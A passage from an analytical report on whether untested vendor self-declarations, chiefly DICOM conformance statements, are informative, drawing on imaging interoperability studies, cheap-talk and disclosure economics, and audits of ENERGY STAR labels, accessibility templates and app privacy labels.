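The survey mainly addresses interoperability, one of the three questions about a DICOM product, because Clunie could predict which products would not work together. It also shows that vendors could follow a template. But he could not tell whether a well-formed statement was accurate. His sample also left out the vendors that ignored him, which may have written worse statements or none at all.

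Clunie praised the statements, while readers surveyed in 2017 complained about them. Both findings can be right, because Clunie checked only for the layout and a limited set of facts about network services, and the later readers wanted to know more.

### Faults in working equipment

The University of Montreal Hospital published rare figures on connecting all the imaging systems in a large hospital. Between February and December 2002, it installed a new image archive and network for 95 systems, including nine CT scanners and five magnetic resonance scanners. Alain Gauvin presented the results at the 2003 RSNA meeting, and the source used here is a news report of them, *Large-scale PACS initiatives require on-site DICOM testing* (Ridley, 2003).

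Forty-nine percent of the systems needed some enhancement before they could join the network. In the simplest cases, this meant unlocking software already on the machine, but some needed new hardware. For 14%, the hospital could not get a native DICOM connection and had to capture the video signal instead.

The researchers recorded and analysed the network traffic, then graded the problems they found from 1 to 3, taking into account how well a workaround had dealt with each one.

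| Grade | Meaning | Share of the 95 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight inconvenience | 41% |
| 2 | Substantial effect on interoperability | 22% |
| 3 | Connection unusable | 1% (one system) |

The news report does not make clear whether each system received only one grade, but if so, nearly two-thirds had some problem. Only one connection was unusable, because of a fault in shifting images in angiography (X-ray imaging of blood vessels). This is fairly encouraging for a hospital manager, since almost everything could be made to work. But more than a fifth of the systems had a substantial problem, and it took on-site testing to find this out.

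The Montreal study measured interoperability, but it cannot show how many vendors had made false statements because it does not separate devices that broke DICOM's rules from old devices that had never claimed the missing functions. Gauvin concluded only that "a conformance statement does not fully describe interoperability."

The German tests of patient CDs come closer to measuring conformance. Hospitals often gave patients their images on a disc to take to another doctor, and by 2005 doctors were complaining that many discs did not work. The German Roentgen Society, a radiologists' association, and OFFIS, a computer science institute in Oldenburg, wrote a specification for them and began testing discs. *DICOM-CDs for Communicating Radiological Images* (Mildenberger, Riesmeier and colleagues, 2006) reports that the specification was based on DICOM and an IHE profile.

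At the 2006 German Congress of Radiology, the organizers invited users to hand in discs for a short test and received 65, made with 44 products from 27 vendors. Software checked the file system, folders and DICOM index file and scanned for malicious programs, while people tried the image viewer and inspected the label. According to Ridley's *Testing procedure improves usability of DICOM CDs* (2007), another press report of a talk, 74% of the discs violated the specification, and a further 5% were defective or contained no DICOM data.

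Some of the errors were elementary. DICOM allows only short file names made of capital letters, digits and underscores, and many discs broke the rules for naming files or folders. Peter Mildenberger, who gave the talk, called this "a beginner's mistake for DICOM programmers." Other discs had missing or empty fields in the index, or images in the wrong encoding. Some of the viewers did not start, or required administrator rights that a doctor is unlikely to have on a hospital computer.

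The 74% reflects more than conformance to DICOM, because the German specification added requirements of its own, such as a label with the patient's name and date of birth. Labels were often missing and almost always incomplete, so a disc could fail even if every file on it followed DICOM. The sample may also be skewed toward faulty discs, since users chose whether to take part and a doctor who had struggled with a disc had more reason to submit it. Even so, the naming errors clearly violated the standard, and they occurred in products that vendors had already sold.

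In August 2007, Healthcare in Europe's *Most DICOM-CDs do not meet standards* reported a similar result. It said that 74% of discs "from 87 different manufacturers" did not comply, 5% were defective, and less than half of the remaining 21% met the requirements for DICOM discs, so about one disc in ten was fully satisfactory. The first two percentages are identical to those of 2006, which suggests that they come from the same test, but 65 discs could hardly represent 87 manufacturers. Either the testers had examined more discs by then and got the same percentages, or the reporter mixed up some numbers. It would be unwise to count this report as independent confirmation.

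Mildenberger said that companies had learned from the test and quickly improved their products, although the report of his talk has no figures for a second round. The project continued until 2009, and OFFIS describes a certification procedure for systems that create the discs. In this case, poor results for untested products led a professional society to set up the independent testing that DICOM does not provide.

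### What archives turn out to support

The most detailed measurements come from *Quantitative Evaluation of PACS Query/Retrieve capabilities* (Boufahja, Nichols and Pangon, 2020), written by three employees of General Electric (GE), which sells medical imaging systems. They tested 46 installed archives from 26 vendors, some in daily use at hospitals and others test systems. (PACS, for picture archiving and communication system, is the usual name for a hospital's image archive.) They deliberately ignored the vendors' conformance statements and sent each archive queries to find out what it could do.

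*Systems and methods for device query/retrieve capability discovery*, a patent application by one of the three (Boufahja, 2021), describes the method. To test whether an archive can search by date of birth, the software first requests the records of known patients with the date of birth left blank. If the archive fills in at least one date, it can return that field. The software then searches for a patient using the correct date, which should produce a match, and repeats the search with a wrong date, which should not. The wrong date is needed because an archive may ignore a search term it does not support, and it would then return the patient both times. Similar pairs of queries test whether the archive can search a range of dates.

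All the archives supported the basic search and the usual retrieval method, C-MOVE. At most 40% supported C-GET, and the share was 20% among archives in daily use. Clunie had noticed the same imbalance in vendors' documents 24 years earlier, and *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, a white paper from 2016, also describes C-MOVE as far more widely implemented than C-GET. On this point, the statements and the machines show the same pattern, though they come from different products and decades.

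The archives differed much more in the fields they could search. Boufahja and colleagues report these shares, without adjusting for each vendor's share of the market:

| Field | Archive can return it | Archive can search for an exact value | Archive can search by range, list or wildcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the study | Over 85% | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Patient ID | Over 85% | Over 85% | 70–85% |
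| Patient's date of birth | 70–85% | 50–70% | 50–70% |
| Date of the series | 30–50% | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Name of the scanning protocol | 30–50% | Under 20% | Under 20% |

The gap for dates of birth worried the researchers because many products use name and date of birth together to tell patients apart. The gap for series matters to anyone who wants to collect data automatically. A study may contain several series of images, and the simplest way to find all the series made last week is to search by series date. This works only if the archive supports range searches on that field and allows searches for series without first specifying the study. Fewer than half of the archives allowed such direct searches, so a program that relied on them would fail at most hospitals.

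Most of these search fields are optional under DICOM, so an archive that lacks them still conforms. The study is mainly about interoperability, or what a new product can rely on existing archives to support. Its sample is not random, and GE had a commercial interest in the method because it was seeking a patent on it. However, adjusting for market share changed most of the results only modestly, and the tests are easy to describe and repeat.

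The researchers also explain why a conformance statement may be a poor guide here. Many vendors list the fields an archive can search but not the kinds of search it allows. Local settings also vary, so two hospitals with the same version of the same archive may be able to search different fields, which the statements seldom mention. The DICOM Standards Committee has since dealt with part of the problem by including a column for the type of matching in the query tables of its current template. Vendors still can't state every customer's local settings in advance.

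### The missing test of accuracy

No published study appears to have tested products against their conformance statements row by row and counted the false entries. Clunie read statements without testing the products. GE's researchers tested products but did not consult the statements, and the Montreal and German teams looked for faults but did not report whether the vendors had disclosed them.

The remaining evidence is testimony from engineers. In the patent application, Boufahja writes that official statements are "not always fully accurate", because some archives lack search functions that their vendors declare and others have functions that their vendors never mention. Eichelberg, Riesmeier and Jensch similarly reported incomplete support for claimed services in 2002. But Boufahja gives no numbers, and a patent applicant has a reason to stress the problem the invention would solve. We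 can be fairly confident that some statements are inaccurate, but we can't tell whether the error rate is closer to one row in ten or one in a thousand.

The study would be feasible, at least for search and retrieval functions. Boufahja and colleagues suggest further research on validating conformance statements automatically, and the patent application describes software that would fill in a machine-readable statement from an archive's responses to test queries. A researcher could compare that statement with the vendor's and count the functions that appear in only one. The researcher would have to test each product with its factory settings, or at least know what the hospital had changed, because a function that an administrator had switched off would otherwise look like a false claim by the vendor.

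## Can a declaration nobody has tested carry information?

A declaration carries information if it gives a reader good reason to change an estimate. An untested declaration can do this if vendors whose products conform are more likely to make it than vendors whose products don't.

Suppose a hospital can choose among 1,000 products, and 600 of them conform to a standard. Vendors declare conformity for 95% of the conforming products, which gives 570 true declarations, and for 40% of the other 400, which gives 160 false ones. A product picked at random has a 60% chance of conforming, while one picked from the 730 with a declaration has a chance of 570/730, or about 78%.

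Now suppose that 95% of the vendors with non-conforming products also declare conformity. They make 380 false declarations, so the chance that a declared product conforms is 570/950, or 60%. That is the same as before the declaration, so the hospital has learned nothing from it.

| Share of non-conforming vendors that declare conformity | Chance that a product with a declaration conforms | Chance that a product without one conforms |
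|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 78% | 11% |
| 10% | 93% | 8% |
| 0% | 100% | 7% |

The last column shows that a missing declaration can also be informative. But even in the second row, more than one declaration in five is false, so a hospital would be unwise to skip its own tests.

Nobody has measured these shares for DICOM. Economists have studied the more general question of why a seller with a poor product would ever refrain from praising it.

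### When lying costs nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. If the two coordinate on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces a flawed proof that such equilibria exist with a correct one.

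Only ranges remain informative when vendors want buyers to overestimate quality. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Buyers want the most accurate estimate possible, while the vendor wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. If buyers believed exact figures, a vendor with a quality of 60 would report 70. Buyers would learn to subtract 10, vendors would add more, and the figures would soon carry no information.

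The vendor can still credibly say "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above. A buyer who hears "low" estimates 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" estimates 65. A vendor with a quality of exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Vendors below 30 do better with "low" because the estimate they want is closer to 15, and those above 30 do better with "high" because theirs is closer to 65.

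If the vendor wanted the buyer to overestimate by only 5 points, it could credibly report which of three ranges applied, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If it wanted an overestimate of 25 points or more, no division into ranges would be credible, and the buyer would learn nothing.

The result assumes that the sender knows the truth, that both sides know how far their interests diverge, and that the receiver draws sensible conclusions. Even then, communication may fail. If buyers ignore everything vendors say, vendors have no reason to choose their words carefully, and buyers are then right to ignore them.

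In the extreme case, every vendor wants the sale regardless of the product's quality. All of them would declare conformity, and the hospital would learn nothing from the declaration (the first row of the table). Real buyers can even be misled, because some believe the claims. In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato bought baseball cards in Internet auctions, half from sellers who claimed high quality and half from sellers who made modest claims or none, and had the cards professionally graded. They found that some buyers in this market paid more for cards with high claims without getting better cards.

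An untested claim is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest. For example, AGFA HealthCare says that its archive always returns the allergies field empty. A hospital can reasonably believe this without a test, because the company had nothing obvious to gain by inventing it.

### When a lie pays

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into cheap talk models, in which the sender can lie without penalty, and models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A vendor's declaration falls between the two, because the vendor can lie but may be penalized for it. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) studies a model in which the sender can use both free messages and messages that carry a penalty for falsification. As that penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily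 close to pure cheap talk.

For a vendor that cares only about money, a lie pays if

gain from the lie > chance of detection × loss if detected.

Suppose a vendor could make an extra $100,000 in profit by claiming a function its archive lacks. If the hospital found out, repairs, compensation and lost future sales would cost the vendor $500,000.

| Case | Gain | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Does the lie pay? |
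|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | 90% | $500,000 | $450,000 | No |
| Harder to detect | $100,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Larger gain | $600,000 | 90% | $500,000 | $450,000 | Yes |
| Smaller loss | $100,000 | 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 | Yes |

With the original gain and loss, a vendor that lies breaks even at a 20% chance of detection. In the third case, the vendor would gain from lying even if detection were certain. In the last case, a vendor that is caught only gives back what it gained, so lying is profitable unless detection is certain.

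If the hospital took five years to discover the lie, a $500,000 loss would be worth about $310,000 today at 10% interest, and the break-even chance would rise from 20% to 32%. The manager who approved the claim may also have left by then.

The loss can come from the market instead of a court. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is the classic account. According to the summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), sellers in this model expect future prices to exceed the cost of production, so they keep quality high to protect those profits. A company about to leave the market therefore has much less to lose.

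*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) estimates what a reputation is worth in one small market. An established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay more under his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price. If he sold each batch for $20, losing his reputation would cost him $1.62 a sale, so a lie that gained him $20 would leave him worse off after 13 more sales. The percentage may be quite different for an imaging vendor, which makes far fewer and larger sales.

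The chance of detecting a false entry in a vendor's statement depends on how many buyers might test it. Suppose each hospital has a 2% chance of testing a particular entry. With 20 hospitals, the chance that at least one tests it is about 33%, and with 200 it is about 98%. Each hospital can therefore benefit from tests that others might run, but only if the hospital that finds the fault tells the others or the vendor has to fix it for everyone. If the hospital stays quiet, the vendor may lose only that customer's goodwill.

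A claim can therefore be informative before anyone tests it. A vendor has to decide whether to make the claim without knowing who will check it, and the possibility of a check may deter the vendor from making a false one. This deterrence moves the hospital from the top row of the first table towards the bottom.

An untested declaration can carry information only if there is a real prospect that someone will test it. If vendors learn that nobody ever does, they can expect to lose nothing by making a false claim, however precisely they word it. Hospitals that find the statements reliable also have less reason to keep testing, and vendors may notice this.

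### How well this fits medical imaging

DICOM meets some of the conditions that make untested claims informative. The hospital has the machine on site, and its engineers try the main functions soon after installation. A false claim about a whole SOP class is almost certain to be caught quickly, because negotiation exposes it. The vendor then has an angry customer and may not be paid.

Once the hospital has signed the contract, both sides also want the connection to work, and a vendor that has misdescribed its product makes the job harder for its own engineers. Their interests diverge most before the sale, when a vendor might be tempted to add a false row to its conformance statement to win a tender, though even then a claim that will fail in the first week isn't very attractive.

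The entries in a conformance statement differ greatly in how easy they are to check. Staff may overlook a blank allergies field. An error in how a product handles a lost network connection may stay hidden until the network fails, and few hospitals would check how every private attribute passes through an archive. The rows that describe everyday functions therefore deserve the most trust, because a false one would soon cause trouble.

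A vendor that makes a false statement may also lose less than it seems. AGFA HealthCare, for example, disclaims liability for errors in its statement, and hospitals seldom publish what they find. A hospital can increase the loss by writing the most important entries into the purchase contract, and the fines in some AI laws could do the same for AI developers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why such guarantees are useful when a buyer cannot judge quality directly. A lawyer would struggle to prove their skill to a client, but both can see who wins the case, so the lawyer can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Similarly, a vendor could agree to be paid in full only when a named function works with the hospital's archive. In Grossman's model, a rational buyer is suspicious of a seller who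 offers less than a full warranty, because the buyer assumes that the seller profits from the missing coverage at the buyer's expense.

Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often. He noted that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold burglar alarms. The imaging vendors similarly know the most about their products, but their disclaimers leave the risk of a wrong entry with the hospital.

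### What silence should tell a buyer

So far the vendor has been able to lie. Grossman also considers a seller who can keep quiet but cannot lie, for example because buyers can check every claim for free after the sale and return the goods. His example is a sealed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it holds and may state a minimum.

If the seller says the box holds "at least six" apples, a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have mentioned it. The seller can foresee this and therefore discloses the true number.

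Economists call this "unraveling". The seller with the best product discloses first, to stand out. The second-best seller is then the best of those still silent and has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing. Grossman's argument also applies to a monopolist, because the pressure comes from suspicious buyers, not competitors.

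Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The buyer considers the salesman's motives and assumes anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

The conclusion is striking, since it implies that a law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary. But it needs strong premises:

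- Sellers know the quality of their own products, and buyers know that they know.
- Sellers can make a claim, and buyers can verify it, at negligible cost.
- Lying is impossible, or certain to fail.
- Buyers know what the seller could have disclosed, and they notice when it is missing.
- Buyers assume the worst about anything missing.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the theory and evidence, adds that buyers must agree on what counts as better quality and be willing to pay for it, and that competing sellers must not interact strategically. For example, two rivals may both prefer not to disclose if doing so would push them into a price war.

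Cost alone can stop the process partway. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, all equally likely, and proving a product's value costs $10. Sellers with products worth less than $20 will stay silent. Their products are worth $10 on average, so buyers will pay $10 for one. A seller with a $20 product would also be left with $10 after paying for the proof. If the proof cost $25, sellers with products worth less than $50 would stay silent.

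The DICOM template helps with the fourth premise. Grossman concedes that a buyer may have "no idea of what to ask", for example about a house, which can have countless defects. The template is in effect the same long list of questions for every vendor, so a hospital can notice a missing function it would not have thought to ask about.

The inference is weaker when an entire document is missing. In the tender Clunie described, a buyer who assumed the worst would have rejected four qualified bidders.

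### Do people read silence as bad news?

Unraveling depends on buyers being suspicious of silence, and laboratory experiments suggest that many people are not suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence was bad news. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about it.

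Jin and colleagues also asked participants about their beliefs. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. Withholding was therefore a sensible response to the receivers they faced.

An example with products graded from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) shows why feedback matters. If buyers guess that silent sellers' products average grade 2.5, sellers with grades 1 and 2 gain by staying silent, and everyone else discloses. The true average among the silent sellers is then about 1.5. If buyers learn this and lower their guess to 1.5, sellers with grade 2 will start to disclose, leaving only grade 1 silent. If buyers never find out, sellers with grade 2 will stay silent. Hospitals may be in this position, because they seldom buy an image archive and rarely learn how the products they rejected would have performed.

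The laboratory game leaves out many complications of real markets, including the cost of disclosure and buyers' other sources of information. Field studies include them, and sellers in those studies also often keep quiet. Dranove and Jin describe Mathios's research on salad dressing. Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory, many producers of high-fat dressings did not state the fat content. Dressings without this information varied widely in fat, and those with the most lost significant sales once producers had to disclose it. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels should not have hurt sales.

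Health insurance gives a more mixed result. Jin found that only about half of US health maintenance organizations, which provide insurance and care together, voluntarily published their quality scores through a national committee. Some of the others had already supplied the data but told the committee not to publish it under their names, so cost was not the main reason for withholding it. A later study by Jin and Sorensen found that the organizations that agreed to publication scored better on average, but the two groups overlapped, so a refusal to publish was a poor guide to any one insurer's quality.

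The best performers sometimes withhold information too. Bond and Zeng, in *Silence is Safest*, cite a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings disclosed theirs to stand out from the worst. A vendor with a strong reputation may likewise see little point in advertising what its customers already assume.

A claim can even be a sign that the opposite is true. Dranove and Jin report Edelman's finding that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, which certified sites as trustworthy, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe issuing seals without substantial verification. In the example of the 1,000 products, if 95% of the vendors with non-conforming products declared conformity but only 50% of the others did, a declaration would lower the estimated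 chance that a product conforms from 60% to 44%.

The field evidence supports some of the theory's more modest predictions. Dranove and Jin find substantial evidence that sellers disclose more when disclosure is easier or benefits them more. For example, eBay sellers posted more photographs after switching to professional software that simplified the process. It seems reasonable to treat silence as a warning, but not to expect that doing so will make everyone disclose.

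### Honest mistakes

The lying condition assumes that the vendor knows the truth, which may be the argument's weakest assumption. If vendors do not know whether their products conform, and 95% of them declare conformity anyway, conforming and non-conforming products get declarations at the same rate. A declaration then leaves the hospital's estimate that a product conforms at 60%, even though no vendor has lied.

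This worry is realistic for DICOM, given the sweeping JPEG claim that Clunie doubted and the beginners' mistakes on the German patient CDs. A penalty for lying does not directly prevent such errors.

The risk of being caught can give the vendor a reason to test its product before publishing the statement. Suppose a test costs $30,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a false entry. If the vendor would otherwise expect to lose $450,000 from a false entry, as in the starting case above, the test saves $45,000 on average and is worth running. If hospitals would catch only 10% of false entries, the expected saving falls to $5,000 and the vendor is better off not testing. Outside checks therefore matter for honest vendors as well as dishonest ones.

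A duty to disclose can also backfire. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that sellers who must publish everything they find may look for less. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects. A declaration that requires particular tests avoids part of this problem, because the seller cannot avoid disclosure by not running them.

### Vague wording

A vendor can avoid being caught by making a claim that no test could contradict. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". The claim is easy to make, but a patient cannot verify it without knowing what "best" means. The word "carefully" in Philips's claim about its testing is similarly vague.

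An AI developer could likewise write that a model has "strong safeguards", and almost no observation would prove this false. If the developer writes that the model refused 98 of 100 test requests, someone with the same requests and access to the same model could repeat the test and get a different result. The developer risks being contradicted by making the second claim, so a reader has more reason to believe it.

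A precise figure can also mislead. Dranove and Jin note that when producers publish figures about quality, consumers might trust them because they infer that others can verify them. That inference is sound only if someone outside the company can check the figures. If the developer keeps the 100 requests secret so that nobody else can run them, the figure looks checkable but is closer to cheap talk.

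### Selective truth

A seller can also mislead using only true, specific statements. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts the salesman has. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable facts, so a rational buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported.

Suppose a company runs 20 tests and publishes the five best results, the lowest of which is 97%. Only a buyer who knows that there were 20 tests can infer that the other 15 scored 97% or less, and even that buyer can't tell whether they scored 96% or 20%. Milgrom's result on full disclosure assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves others to study the case where the buyer can't verify how many facts there are.

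The fixed headings of the DICOM template limit this kind of selection. But someone has to choose the headings, and sellers may neglect whatever the headings leave out. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Lu of US nursing homes after a government program began to publish some of the quality measures it collected. The homes did not improve significantly on the published measures, and they got worse on the unpublished ones.

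## What happened when self-declarations in other fields were tested?

Nobody appears to have published a row-by-row test of DICOM conformance statements, but auditors and researchers have run comparable tests on suppliers' declarations about energy use, accessibility and privacy. The share of products with at least one mismatch ranged from 2% to 94% across the studies, partly because testers chose products and counted errors differently, and partly because the schemes themselves differ.

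### Energy labels before and after certification

ENERGY STAR is a voluntary US label for products that use less energy than comparable models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992, and the Department of Energy joined in 1996. By 2009, more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models. In most product categories, a manufacturer got the label by sending in its own figures and certifying that the model met the specification.

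Between December 2008 and February 2009, EPA's inspector general chose 60 ENERGY STAR-labelled models of DVD products, computer monitors and printers, and bought two units of each. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, tested them. According to the inspector general's report, *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), 118 of the 120 units met the specification. The other two were printers of the same model, which did not go to sleep as soon as the specification required.

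The inspector general also bought 30 units without the label, and 18 of them (60%) met the specification, compared with 98% of the labelled units. The label was therefore informative, but its absence did not show that a unit was inefficient. The specification was fairly easy to meet. DVD products had to use less than 1 watt in standby, and the labelled ones averaged 0.56 watts, so their manufacturers had no need to lie.

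Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, then tried to get the label dishonestly. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how they invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 imaginary products. The program approved 15, rejected two, and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. One approved product was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description, because the energy figures looked plausible.

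Only four of the 20 products needed an independent check. The program rejected a ventilating fan after its staff checked with the designated testing institute, which had never tested it. It also rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. For a room air cleaner, however, the staff only emailed the invented company to ask whether the product met a safety standard, and accepted the answer. They never replied about the fourth product. Requiring outside testing therefore helped only when someone confirmed that the testing had happened.

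The two investigations are compatible. The inspector general tested goods from major retailers, while GAO tested only the application process. Most manufacturers in the inspector general's sample had told the truth, but the program could have done little to stop one that lied.

Household appliances did worse than electronics. In a pilot program that began in 2010, the U.S. Department of Energy (2012) had independent laboratories test 239 labelled models, most of which had probably earned the label through self-declaration. The laboratories first tested one unit of each model. If that unit performed more than 5% worse than the specification, the department could have up to seven more units tested.

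After the first test, 44 models (18%) needed further action. Twelve of them passed after the laboratories tested more units, so failing them on the first test alone would have been unfair. The department referred 24 models, or 10% of the total, to EPA. It did no further testing on the remaining eight, some of which were no longer on sale. Results varied widely by product: none of the 19 water heaters needed further action, but four of the 18 freezers were referred to EPA.

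EPA and the Department of Energy agreed on reforms in September 2009, before GAO published its findings. According to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), third-party certification became mandatory on January 1, 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* adds that certifiers must retest a share of the models every year.

In 2023 the certifiers retested 1,218 models, and 94% complied, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). EPA disqualified 74 models that year, some of which had failed in earlier rounds. Lighting products made up 45 of the 74 but only 11% of the tests. ENERGY STAR now monitors bulb manufacturers with high failure rates more closely.

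The 94% is not directly comparable with the earlier results. EPA can nominate up to half of the models for retesting, as ENERGY STAR explains, and it may well pick suspicious ones. The products and pass marks also differ. These figures show that certified products sometimes fail, but not whether certification made the label more accurate.

### Accessibility declarations

The closest parallel to a DICOM conformance statement is the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), in which a software vendor states how well people with disabilities can use its product. An industry association based the template on Section 508, the US law on the accessibility of technology that federal agencies buy. Each row covers one checkpoint, such as whether every image has a text description that a screen reader can speak to a blind user.

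In *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (2015), DeLancey, a librarian at Western Kentucky University, checked VPATs entry by entry. She collected VPATs for 17 databases and other online products, then used commercial testing software to scan each product's main page, a page of search results and an article. She confirmed by hand every error the software reported.

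The software could assess 189 of the 272 entries in the 17 documents. In 37 of those 189 (19.6%), the vendor had claimed full compliance or marked the checkpoint "n/a", but the scan found a problem. For example, nine vendors claimed full compliance on text descriptions for images, but the scan found faults on that checkpoint in 14 of the 17 products. The error rate among favourable claims must be higher than 19.6%, because the 189 entries include some where the vendor admitted a fault. Almost half of the 13 vendors that considered the video and audio checkpoint relevant admitted that they did not comply at all.

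At least one entry was wrong in 16 of the 17 documents, which is consistent with the 19.6% error rate. Each document had around 11 entries that the software could assess, and if each entry has a 19.6% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 91%. The same arithmetic applies to conformance statements. If only 1% of entries were wrong, a statement with 100 entries would still have a 63% chance of containing an error. The share of documents with errors therefore means little unless the reader knows how many claims each document makes.

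DeLancey had as much trouble getting the documents as Clunie had with DICOM statements in the 1990s. Only one vendor had posted its VPAT online. Another took nine months to send one, and a third had sent nothing after ten months. One vendor forbade her to scan its product, although the license did not prohibit it.

DeLancey concluded that a VPAT should begin a conversation with the vendor. Other librarians have since tried to reduce the work of checking VPATs. In *Trust, But Verify*, Zavala and Reidsma (2020) propose testing only the checkpoints that most websites struggle with, on the theory that errors there suggest the rest of the document is unreliable. They also started a repository where libraries can share their results; hospitals have no such repository for DICOM. Vendors still write the declarations, and the librarians, accessibility specialists and purchasing staff interviewed for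 *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, a study of how libraries use VPATs, tended to see them as useful but closer to marketing than to rigorous documentation.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020. The developer fills in the label by choosing from 32 kinds of data and six purposes, such as advertising, or selects "Data Not Collected". Apple states that it has not verified the answers. Google added a similar section to its store in 2022.

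Xiao, Li and colleagues wrote software to compare these labels with what apps do (*Lalaine*, 2022). The software installed each app on a modified iPhone, tapped through its screens for three minutes and recorded the data the app sent. If the phone gave the app an advertising identifier and the same string then appeared in a message to a server, the app had collected a device identifier, which its label should have listed. The software also inferred the purpose of collecting the data from clues such as who owned the server.

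Of the 5,102 apps that the software tested fully, 3,423 (67%) had inaccurate labels. Of these, 3,281 sent data that the developer had not declared. Others declared the data but gave the wrong purpose or only some of the purposes, and many apps had more than one kind of error.

The 67% doesn't describe the App Store as a whole, because the researchers drew their sample from apps whose code could request sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies. However, the software caught only about 61% of the undeclared uses of data that four students found when they explored 81 apps by hand. About 89% of the problems it reported were genuine.

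Other researchers have used other yardsticks, and *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) lists several of their results.

| What the researchers compared with the label | Apps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data that the app sent | 1,687 iOS apps | 16% sent undeclared data |
| Data that the app sent, and why | 5,102 iOS apps, chosen as described above | 67% had inaccurate labels |
| The app's privacy policy, read by software | The 29.6% of 354,725 iOS apps that had both documents | 88% had possible discrepancies |
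| The app's privacy policy | 40 top Android apps | Almost 80% were inconsistent |

The last two rows compare one declaration with another, so they cannot show which is wrong. For example, a company may write a broad privacy policy that covers data a particular app never collects. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) reports that developers of 84% of paid iOS apps declared in the label that they collected no data, while the privacy policies suggested that the true share was closer to 6.4%. The paper also cautions that policies do not prove what an app does.

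Even these labels carried some information. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) found that 68.6% of iOS apps whose developers claimed to collect no data contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran, compared with 91.4% of apps whose developers declared some data. Choosing apps labelled "Data Not Collected" would therefore have reduced a user's exposure to tracking on average, but the label usually didn't mean there was none.

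Many of the errors were probably honest. Developers build apps partly from other companies' code, for example to show advertisements or count users, and Apple holds the developer responsible for declaring what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues checked the instructions that 18 suppliers of such code gave developers for filling in the label, and found 14 sets incomplete, wrong or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 apps but did not tell developers to declare this. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) also cites a study of Google's labels that found over-reporting as well as under-reporting, and developers have nothing obvious to gain by declaring data they do not collect.

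Some developers who were required to add a privacy label may have picked the quickest answer. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022), a study of over 1.6 million apps, found that half of the developers who had to add a label to release an update chose "Data Not Collected", compared with 41% of those who added one voluntarily. However, the developers who were required to add a label might also have collected less data.

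Google reviews apps for compliance with its data safety policies, according to *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), but there is little sign so far that this has solved the problem of inaccurate declarations. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study which found that 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their data practices.

### Electrical goods and the interests of the testers

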